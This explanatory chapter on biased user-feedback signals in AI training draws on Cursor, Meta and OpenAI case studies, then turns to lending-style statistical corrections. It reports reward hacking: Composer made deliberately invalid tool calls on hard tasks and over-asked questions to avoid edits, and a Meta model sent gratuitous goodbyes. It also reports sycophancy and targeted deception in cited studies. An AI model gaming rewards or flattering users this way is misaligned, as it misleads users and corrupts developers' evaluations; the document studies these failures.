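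Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Tab model on whether programmers accept the model's suggestions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and can display the prediction, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 the model was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to decide when to show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how a reward can set the cut-off. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

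0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is above zero only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes reward will make no suggestion below that threshold. To set a different threshold t, the developer would use rewards of 1 − t and −t. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and for further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The model gets a reward of 0 for showing no suggestion, whether the programmer would have accepted the suggestion 5% or 95% of the time. The resulting data therefore contain no evidence about the suggestion it withheld. As in lending, showing a bad suggestion produces data that correct the mistake, but withholding a good one doesn't.

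When a model doesn't show a programmer a suggestion, the model's developer could still compare what it would have suggested with what the programmer typed next. A lender can't make a similar comparison after refusing a loan. But a programmer who typed something different might still have accepted the suggestion if it had been shown.

Cursor's training method needs data from the current model, so the company releases updates frequently. Releasing a model and collecting data from it took 1.5 to 2 hours each round. Jackson and colleagues report that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01).

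Most of the gain therefore came from fewer rejections. If programmers had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. That is a benefit if interruptions disrupt their work. But these are the company's own figures, and we can't tell from them how many useful suggestions the new model withholds.

### Records that never reach training

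Cursor also makes Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code to complete longer tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, the company runs a set of tests to check that the new version isn't significantly worse.

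At first, Cursor discarded any example in which its agent, Composer, made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never received a negative reward.

An invented example shows why this was hard to see in the rewards. Suppose the agent earns 1 for completing a task and −1 for failing. It completes 90% of 50 easy tasks and 30% of 50 hard ones, for a total of 60 tasks and an average reward of 0.2. If it instead makes a broken call on every hard task, Cursor discards those 50 records. The agent then completes only 45 tasks, but its average recorded reward rises to 0.8. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples.

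Another problem arose because part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. A bad edit could lower the reward, so Composer could avoid a penalty by not writing code. Training therefore led it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, which stabilized the behaviour.

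In an A/B test, which compares versions of a product on different groups of users, the company measured these changes for Composer 1.5:

- Agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%.
- Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.
- Response delays fell by 10.3%.

Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures can also miss failures, because users may give up without sending a dissatisfied message, and an agent that avoids difficult edits may have more of its edits survive.

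Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will notice. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it must improve the model. The two failures show how important that condition is. A user who got a broken call or an unnecessary question may well have been annoyed, but the model could not learn from that annoyance until Cursor changed what it recorded or rewarded.

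### Heart reactions at Meta

Meta tried training on a much rarer signal. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response to add a heart, called a Love Reaction, but only about 0.1% of messages get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already like the chatbot may both give hearts and come back.

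The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. They labeled responses with a heart 1 and responses with no reaction 0, and raised the share with hearts to 10%.

A zero could therefore mean that the user disliked the response, or that they liked it but didn't react. Suppose that of every 100,000 responses, 60,000 satisfy the user and about 100 receive a heart. Then at least 59,900 satisfying responses would have the label 0.

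This matters because satisfied users seem more likely to leave a heart on some kinds of response than on others, so heart rates may not rank responses by satisfaction. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in areas such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and that users often left them to end a conversation warmly. The resulting reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual responses, so the researchers expected it to be useful mainly for tone and style.

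P[Love] also penalized some valid refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that turns down their request. Filtering out unsafe examples with a simple classifier helped only slightly. The researchers left most of the data unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

P[Love] predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, average P[Love] scores on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts in live tests. However, Meta had not trained any of those versions directly to earn hearts, so the result doesn't rule out overoptimization.

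Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, giving P[Love] a different weight in each and keeping the weights of the helpfulness and safety rewards the same. They assigned users to the versions at random.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Heart rate compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
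| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length barely changed.

The rise in goodbyes was a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, probably in part because satisfied users tend to react as they leave. The aggressive version began ending conversations for no reason and answered gibberish with repeated goodbyes. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also scores highly for helpfulness, but they did not test this.

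### What random assignment fixes

If Meta had let users choose a version, the most enthusiastic users might have chosen the new ones and left more hearts regardless of the response. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in how readily people leave hearts, so a large enough difference in the rate of hearts can be attributed to the models.

The evidence is much stronger for the 28% gain than for the 9.7% gain. At a rate of 0.1%, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, so a 28% gain would raise the count to about 1,280 and a 9.7% gain to about 1,097. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 0.7% to 19%. This interval assumes that prompts are independent, but Meta randomized users, and one user may leave dozens of hearts. If this clustering doubled the variance, the smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant, but the larger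 one would remain so.

Random assignment also doesn't make hearts a measure of satisfaction. Suppose the baseline satisfies users 50% of the time, and 0.2% of satisfied users leave a heart. That produces 1,000 hearts per million responses. If a new version satisfies users only 48% of the time, but its warm farewells raise the share of satisfied users who leave a heart to 0.267%, it will get about 1,280 hearts per million responses, 28% more than the baseline.

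Meta measured hearts per prompt, which could also have contributed to the increase. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close conversations. If the average conversation shrank from five prompts to four with the same number of hearts, the rate would rise by 25%. Counting hearts per user would avoid this problem.

### The sycophantic ChatGPT update

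On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, or too ready to please and agree with users. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The fullest account of the episode is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

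The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic by weakening its main reward signal, which the company believed had been limiting sycophancy. It said that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable responses and had likely amplified the shift.

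Changes that pass tests separately can fail together. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores 0.4 points in favour of the flattering answer. The honest answer still scores 0.6 points higher with any one change, but the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher with all three.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no specific test for it before deployment. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

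The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between pairs of responses, and usage patterns. If people tend to approve of flattery in the moment, both the training signal and the test will favour it. A larger test would have measured that approval more precisely, but not whether the advice was good.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In its later account, it also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. Neither account reports what happens when only the thumbs signal is removed, so they don't establish how much user feedback contributed to the sycophancy.

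A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) described a different reward signal with an unintended effect. A reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. The metaphors also spread to responses without the personality, and some appeared in data used to train a later model. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data. The article did not discuss thumbs ratings or report the results of OpenAI's plan to measure long-term satisfaction.

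### Earlier warnings and later ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had already studied this risk by repeatedly training small language models on thumbs ratings from simulated users. When these users rewarded harmful responses, the models reliably learned to give them, and some learned to deceive users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such responses, a model could learn to behave badly with those users and appropriately with everyone else.

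An invented example shows why so few users can matter. Suppose an honest response scores 0.6 with every user, while a harmful one scores 0.9 with 2% of users and 0.1 with the rest. Giving everyone the harmful response would lower the average to 0.116, but giving it only to the 2% would raise the average from 0.6 to 0.606. A model can learn this strategy if conversations reveal which users are which, yet the harmful responses would barely show up in a test of average behaviour. In the experiments, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem.

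Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the model being trained could learn other harmful behavior that the filter missed. In a simulated booking service, the filter stopped the model from lying about whether a booking had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage users from booking at all.

The researchers designed the simulated feedback to reward bad behaviour, so the experiments can't show how often real users would reward it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that users rated from late 2024 to late 2025. The study used a classifier to look for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Those with a moderate or severe risk of this had a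 higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

Users did penalize some harms once they noticed them. Ratings were well below average when a conversation showed that a user had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Ratings were above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, perhaps because they didn't know the beliefs were false. The study can't show that users preferred the risky behaviour itself, because they never rated an alternative response to the same conversation.

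The share of risky interactions in the rated data rose over the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. Different people may have started giving feedback, or the model may have made fewer simple mistakes. Suppose 100 users complain about simple mistakes and 5 others rate risky conversations, so that risky conversations make up 4.8% of the records. If a better model halves the complaints, that share rises to 9.1% without any increase in risky conversations.

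### Do models change how users judge them?

In the discussion so far, users' opinions of a given response are fixed, and the filters determine which opinions the developer sees. Deployment could also change users' opinions, as in the formal models of changing preferences. Someone who had spent time with an earlier version of the model would then rate the same response differently than they would have otherwise.

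A single flattering conversation can affect both users' judgement and their ratings of the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. In the 2025 preprint of the same title, participants rated the sycophantic chatbot's responses 9% higher in quality.

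Conversely, more objective responses can apparently lower a chatbot's ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), an objective version of a chatbot got an average satisfaction score of 3.76, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, and a trust score of 3.73, compared with 4.26. Training on such ratings would reward sycophancy, but neither result shows that people's standards had changed.

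Ratings also depend on who chose to use the product. In two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned a partner. They rated the AI as more empathetic than a human only if they had chosen the AI. An assessment by another language model showed no difference in empathy between the AI's messages to people who had chosen it and to those who had not, so the gap seems to come from the raters. A company that hears only from people who chose its chatbot will overestimate how much others would like it.

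The conversations then changed what people wanted. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The effect also appeared among people who had originally wanted a human. This change could be reasonable, since people rated the AI's support more highly than they had expected to. But it also means earlier use affects who later chooses the product and so can rate it. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues found a similar shift towards AI, but only among people whose conversations turned personal.

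*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a three-week experiment in which participants rated a sycophantic chatbot as understanding them better as the weeks went on. The chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations, so the increase can't have come from accumulated information about them. These ratings also rose among users of a neutral chatbot, though more slowly, so part of the increase may be familiarity. Other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers did not retrain the chatbot on the changed ratings, so the experiment does not test how those ratings would affect the model.

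Repeated use can also make a style less appealing. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults that varied how strongly a language model tried to build a relationship with its users. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. A developer using first-session ratings would have overestimated the lasting advantage in engagement almost threefold. Both styles received similar helpfulness ratings throughout.

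Measuring whether users come back may not solve the problem. Users found the relationship-seeking versions less engaging over time but grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The trial found no discernible benefit to these users' psychological or social health, so people may keep returning to a chatbot they enjoy less and that isn't helping them.

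## Corrections that reuse the labels already held

Collecting new outcomes can be slow and expensive, so lenders and developers often try to correct the data they have. Most of these corrections either give some recorded cases more weight or fill in the missing outcomes.

*Inverse-propensity weighting* weights each observed case by 1/e(x), where e(x) is its propensity. A borrower who had a 10% chance of acceptance therefore counts ten times. In this invented example, a lender has 1,000 applicants of two kinds.

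| Kind | Applicants | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Repaid | Weight | Weighted repayments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 90% | 450 | 405 | 1.11 | 450 |
| B | 500 | 10% | 50 | 30 | 10 | 300 |

Of the 500 borrowers, 435 repaid, or 87%. The weighted figure is 750 out of 1,000, or 75%, which is correct if labels are missing at random, meaning that refused applicants of each kind would have repaid as often as accepted ones. Weights based on the file can't correct for unrecorded facts, as Schubert and colleagues found when they weighted by ECG alone.

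Weighting also makes estimates less precise. Here, 50 borrowers carry half of the total weight, so a few unusual defaults among them would change the result noticeably. The *effective sample size* measures this loss:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In the example, the effective sample size is 180, so the 500 loans give roughly the precision of 180 equally weighted ones. The loss of precision can be much larger in real data. For the German bank's 4,000 accepted loans, Bücker calculates an effective sample size of 342 when the weights depend only on recorded features, and 154 in a model where acceptance also depends on whether the applicant would repay.

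### Combining weights with predictions

A *doubly robust* estimator starts with a predicted outcome for every applicant, then uses the weighted errors on accepted applicants to correct those predictions. If m(x) is the predicted chance of repayment, the estimate is the average over all applicants of

m(x) + (O / e(x)) · (Y − m(x))

For refused applicants, *O* is 0, so only the prediction remains. The table shows the example's results when the lender is right about kind A but may be wrong about kind B. The true repayment rate is 75%.

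| Predicted repayment for B | Assumed acceptance rate for B | Predictions alone | Weights alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (wrong) | 10% (right) | 85% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% (right) | 20% (wrong) | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 80% (wrong) | 20% (wrong) | 85% | 60% | 80% |

The combined estimate is correct if either the predictions or the propensities are correct, but not if both are wrong.

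Neither method works if the lender uses a threshold that excludes every applicant of kind B. The weight would be 1/0, and there would be no kind B borrowers to weight. Weighting the remaining borrowers would give 90%, the repayment rate for kind A. The doubly robust estimate would be 85% if the model predicted 80% for kind B and 75% if it predicted 60%. There would be no repayment records to correct either prediction. Valdrighi and colleagues found in their lending simulation that using the model's score in place of the missing propensity doesn't solve this.

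### Filling in outcomes for refused applicants

Lenders have long used *reject inference* to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, point out that traditional methods often extrapolate from accepted applicants, who may differ from refused ones. Their method uses an outlier detector to choose which refused applicants to label.

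Heckman's 1979 selection model allows for unrecorded facts by fitting one equation for acceptance and another for repayment, and letting the unrecorded influences on the two be correlated. If an officer accepts someone with a weak file, something outside the file probably counted in that person's favour, and the model estimates how such advantages relate to repayment. It usually assumes that the unrecorded influences are normally distributed. The estimate is more reliable if some factor affects acceptance but not repayment, such as which officer handles the application, as in the comparisons of judges.

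Kozodoi and colleagues tested these methods on microloans in Spain. The lender, Monedo, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including some it would normally have refused, so the researchers could measure performance on the full range of applicants. In that sample, 66% of loans went bad (the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row), compared with 39% of ordinary accepted loans. The last column shows the average share of bad loans if the lender accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants.

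| Training method | How it treats refused applicants | AUROC | Bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted loans only | Leaves them out | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | Assumes that none would repay | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Hard cut-off | Trusts predictions from accepted loans | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | Assumes they are riskier, by an amount the lender sets | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Two-step Heckman model | Assumes a pattern for unrecorded influences | 0.803 | 23.8% |
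| Reweighting | Assumes that recorded features explain acceptance | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | Labels only selected applicants with confident predictions | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most corrections made little difference, and assuming that every refused applicant would default made results much worse. The researchers' own method, bias-aware self-learning, did best. It leaves out the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, because predictions for them are least reliable. It also leaves out those most similar to accepted applicants, because they add little information. This filtering contributed more to the improvement than any other step.

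Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so Heckman's model may have had little to correct. In a simulation where people used a hidden feature to override the scorecard, Heckman's model beat bias-aware self-learning once they changed more than 20% of decisions. A lender therefore can't tell which method to prefer unless it knows how much hidden information influenced its decisions.

Correcting the evaluation of a model helped more than correcting its training. Kozodoi and colleagues repeatedly drew random outcomes for refused applicants, using an earlier scorecard's predicted default rates, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in the estimated AUROC from 0.123 with accepted loans alone to 0.011. A doubly robust estimator had a typical error of 11.7 percentage points in the share of bad loans, compared with 3.6 when refused applicants were ignored. The researchers attribute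 the larger error to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from thousands of features and the changes needed to apply the method to lending.

A gain in overall accuracy can also be misleading. Bücker cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026), who found that reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise accuracy while recall collapses. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a model identifies.

Another correction relies on a *shadow variable*, which predicts repayment but has no effect on acceptance once repayment and the other features are known. In a 2013 analysis of the German bank, Bücker and colleagues used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable. It had no detectable effect on acceptance, but in a reanalysis Bücker finds that it barely predicts repayment either. None of the bank's 13 characteristics was suitable, and neither were the six available for Lending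 Club. A lender trying to avoid defaults has good reason to use any feature that predicts them, so its own scorecard is unlikely to contain a shadow variable.

### Reweighting preferences for a newer policy

A chatbot developer can calculate weights from the policy's own probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues use these weights to retrain a reward model for a newer policy without collecting more comparisons.

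They assume that the reward model is too simple to represent the judge's preferences exactly. In the earlier example of response length, the straight line that best fit the quality of the old policy's responses rose by 0.03 points per word. Suppose a newer policy writes 300 or 600 words. Quality falls from 10 to 1 between those lengths, so the best line now falls by 0.03 points per word. A reward model fitted to the old responses keeps the rising line however many comparisons it gets. Its scores then push the new policy toward longer, worse responses, so even unlimited training may not reach the best policy.

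To correct this, the developer weights the loss for each pair of responses, a and b. If π₁ is the first policy and πᵢ the current one, the weight is

w = [πᵢ(a) · πᵢ(b)] / [π₁(a) · π₁(b)]

If response a has become three times as likely and response b half as likely, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. The full ratio also includes the probability of the prompt and the chance that the judge prefers a, but both cancel because they are the same under both policies. The correction therefore assumes that judges' preferences haven't changed. It also requires the original policy's probability for every response, which a developer may not have for comparisons collected from other models.

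Ackermann and colleagues prove that weighted training approaches the best reward model available for the newer policy as the number of comparisons grows. But their upper bound on the error is proportional to the largest possible weight, and it would take about four times as many comparisons to offset a doubling of that weight.

### How the weights grow over a long response

Language models generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes to them compound. If each token becomes 1.05 times as likely, a response of 100 tokens becomes 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, times as likely. A pair of such responses gets a weight of about 17,000.

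Other pairs get weights close to zero, and a few heavily weighted pairs can dominate training. If each token in a 200-token pair is equally likely to have become 5% more or 5% less probable, the effective sample size is 61% of the actual number of pairs. If the changes are 20%, it falls to 0.04%, so 278,496 comparisons would have an effective sample size of about 109.

Even this warning sign is unreliable when the largest weights are rare, because a sample may contain none of them. In one of Bücker's simulations, with two million cases, the true effective sample size was 96,000. Three random samples gave estimates of 88,000, 110,000 and 18,000.

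A common remedy is to raise each weight to a power η between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the full correction and 0 removes it. The table shows the effect on the pair whose tokens each became 1.05 times as likely.

| Power η | Weight for the pair |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 131 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.10 |
| 0.001 | 1.01 |

Smaller powers reduce variance by preventing a few pairs from dominating, but they introduce bias because the weighted data resemble the old policy's responses more than the new policy's. Ackermann and colleagues use a power of 0.001 in their main language-model experiments, along with another adjustment that brings large weights even closer to 1.

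### Results on summaries and chatbot answers

Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues work in stages:

1. Sample pairs of responses from the first policy and collect preferences. This happens only once.
2. Train a reward model on these pairs, weighted for the current policy. In the first stage, every weight is 1.
3. Train the policy on 100,000 generated responses, with a KL penalty for moving away from the policy that started the stage.
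4. Reset the optimizer and the part of PPO that predicts future reward, then return to step 2.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts and on short chatbot instructions. An 8-billion-parameter reward model judged both the training pairs and the final comparison with reference answers. The baselines included WPO, which weights DPO's training pairs by their probability under the current policy alone, and RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on new responses with synthetic preference labels.

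| Task and model | Before training | DPO | WPO | PPO | RLP-SPG | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 43.7% | 47.0% | 62.9% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 31.6% | 76.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 72.8% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 28.1% | 64.8% | 64.5% | 47.3% | – | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 27.5% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 64.9%* | – | 78.6% | 79.8% |
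| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 12.5% | 12.4% | 10.9% | 21.3% | 23.6% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 39.3% | 67.6% | 64.5% | 66.1% | 60.8% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

*\*The largest model used GRPO, a related reinforcement-learning method, instead of PPO.*

With three stages, the method beat every baseline, by wide margins on summaries and narrow ones on chatbot answers. Only the first row averages three runs, so the narrow leads could be due to chance. When GPT-4.1 nano replaced the judge, the method's win rate on summaries was 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO. Training a 1-billion-parameter model took 653 minutes instead of 549.

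However, the weights may account for less than half of the improvement. In a single-run comparison, PPO won 59.6% of the time and the full method won 71.7%. Moving the reference policy for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate to 67.5%, which is about 8 of the 12 points gained.

A power of 0.001 also leaves very little of the correction. Even a pair that should have a weight of one in a billion would keep about 98% of its influence. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.4%, with no clear trend, so run-to-run variation could explain much of the remaining four points.

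The full weights did work in a smaller test, where the policy chose points on a plane and the reward model was a tiny neural network. The reweighted reward model became accurate near the current policy, and training came close to the best policy in three stages. For language models, the results support the staged method as a whole but only weakly support the weighting.

### Adjusting user ratings by topic

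Developers can only estimate the chance that a user reacts to a response. *Post-stratification* divides responses into groups, estimates quality within each, and averages the estimates, weighted by each group's share of all responses. If users rate coding answers far more often than recipes, this weighting keeps the coding answers from counting too much.

Weighting doesn't correct for selection within a group. In the earlier example of a chatbot that comments on business plans, 74% of all reactions were positive, although users found only 62% of responses useful. Weighting the chatbot's criticism and praise by how often each occurred gives 73%, which is hardly better, because within both groups users' likelihood of reacting still depended on what they thought of the response.

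*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) explains why more detailed modelling can't solve this problem by itself. For each topic, the developer has two useful counts, thumbs up and thumbs down, but three unknowns: the share of good responses, the chance that a satisfied user reacts, and the chance that a dissatisfied user reacts. For example, 1,000 responses with 30 thumbs up and 60 thumbs down could come from many different combinations of the three.

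| Good responses | Satisfied users who react | Dissatisfied users who react |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | 9% | 9% |
| 600 | 5% | 15% |
| 750 | 4% | 24% |

Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add assumptions about how users react. Their preferred model expects about 7% of satisfied users to leave feedback and dissatisfied users to be about 2.5 times as likely to do so, but allows both figures to vary by topic. If q is the share of good responses and d is how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to react, then

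thumbs down / thumbs up = d · (1 − q) / q

In the example, d = 2.5 implies that 56% of responses are good. Under the model, values of d from about 1.4 to 4.6 are quite plausible, and they imply that between 41% and 70% of responses are good.

They tested the approach on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with GPT-4 scores for responses from several language models. They hid most of the scores and simulated users whose reaction rates depended on topic and satisfaction. In the main test, 62.5% of responses were good. Raw feedback gave an estimate of 26.2%, post-stratification gave 37.9%, and the model with assumptions about users gave 54.8%. That model's 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 repeated simulations but were typically about 40 percentage points wide.

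The model's assumptions also suited the simulation, which drew satisfied users' reaction rates evenly from 2% to 12%. The average was 7%, the centre of the model's assumption. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to react, the model was off by 12.5 points, compared with 0.2 for post-stratification and 2.5 for raw feedback.

For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest setting the assumptions from the overall rates of thumbs up and down, using a shortcut that assumes half of all responses are good. In the example, this gives d = 60/30 = 2. Putting 2 back into the formula gives a quality of 50%, which is what the shortcut assumed. They argue that wide ranges around the assumptions allow for the error, but a developer would still need some independently rated responses to check the result.

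*Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (Gupta and Morandi, 2025) also describes a production system where feedback suggested 34% quality and the "recovered true quality" was 83%. Its abstract doesn't give these figures or name a deployment. The 83% appears to be an estimate from a correction, so it isn't independent evidence that the correction works.

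### Caution where labels are missing

A developer can also try to limit the damage from missing labels without estimating them, for example by using a KL penalty to keep the policy close to a reference model. But if an excellent response and one that exploits a mistake in the reward model are both 50 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, the penalty deducts the same amount from each.

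A stronger penalty can therefore prevent real improvement. When Ackermann and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, β, in ordinary PPO, a value of 0.03 produced a higher score from the judge than the default of 0.05. Ordinary PPO did not match the staged method at any strength they tried. The staged method lets the policy move further from its starting point one stage at a time.

*Pessimistic* reward estimates are meant to penalize uncertainty more directly. Developers can train several reward models and use the lowest score, as Wolf and colleagues tried in their four rounds of RLHF. Suppose three reward models give a familiar response scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and an unfamiliar one scores of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0. The unfamiliar response has the higher average, but using the lowest score favours the familiar one. This is sensible if the 4.0 was a mistake, but if it was correct, the policy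 learns to avoid an excellent response, and later samples are less likely to include the comparisons that would reveal the error.

Pessimism can also fail when reward models trained on the same comparisons all overrate the same unfamiliar response, because even the lowest score is then too high.

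## Corrections that collect new labels on purpose

If a lender never lends to a certain kind of applicant, it can't learn from its old records how those applicants would repay. It has to make some of those loans to find out. This is *exploration*, which means deliberately taking some actions to learn from their outcomes.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, and the lender's model accepts 6,000 of them. A repaid loan earns €200 and a default costs €800, so a group is profitable only if more than 80% of its members repay. Of the 4,000 refused applicants, 1,000 have no credit history, and 90% of them would repay. Of the other 3,000, 50% would repay. The lender doesn't know these repayment rates, so it accepts 5% of the refused applicants at random.

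| Refused applicants | Number | Random loans | Expected repayments | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No credit history | 1,000 | 50 | 45 | €5,000 profit |
| Others | 3,000 | 150 | 75 | €45,000 loss |
| Total | 4,000 | 200 | 120 | €40,000 loss |

The lender pays €40,000 for 200 labels, or €200 each. If its ordinary borrowers repay at 90%, they bring in €600,000 in profit, and the experiment costs about 7% of that. In return, the lender may discover that people with no credit history are good customers. Another 1,000 of them would bring in about €100,000. Fifty loans are barely enough to judge the group, though. With 45 repaid, the 95% confidence interval for the group's true repayment rate runs from about 79% to 96%, which still includes the break-even rate of 80%.

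The lottery restores overlap because every refused applicant now has a 5% propensity to receive a loan, instead of zero. The lender knows this propensity exactly because it set the odds, and no loan officer's hunch affected who won. Labels are therefore missing at random, and a weighted analysis can count each random loan as 20 refused applicants.

Real lotteries can be expensive. In the Spanish microloan data that Kozodoi and colleagues used, 66% of the randomly approved loans went bad.

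### Randomized decision rules

Applicants don't all need the same chance of acceptance. Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, prove that with enough data a lender can get as close as it likes to the best lending rule, provided that every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. The proof assumes that the population doesn't change and that decisions depend only on recorded features. Accepting every twentieth applicant would also work if the order of applications had nothing to do with repayment, since the proof doesn't strictly require randomness.

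They also prove that a series of fixed thresholds can fail permanently. This happens if the first threshold is stricter than the best one and retraining never leads the lender to accept people it used to refuse. Not every model meets the second condition, because a formula fitted to accepted applicants also makes predictions about refused ones. Some of those predictions may be high enough for the lender to relax its threshold, although it would then be trusting the formula about people it has never observed.

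In a simulation with US credit scores, a new bank needed 70% of its loans to be repaid and at first lent only to people above a certain score. When this initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the model trained on the resulting loans was essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. Lower cut-offs could lead to nearly the best decisions.

One of the proposed rules accepts everyone whose score, measured from the cut-off, is zero or more. It accepts anyone below that with probability

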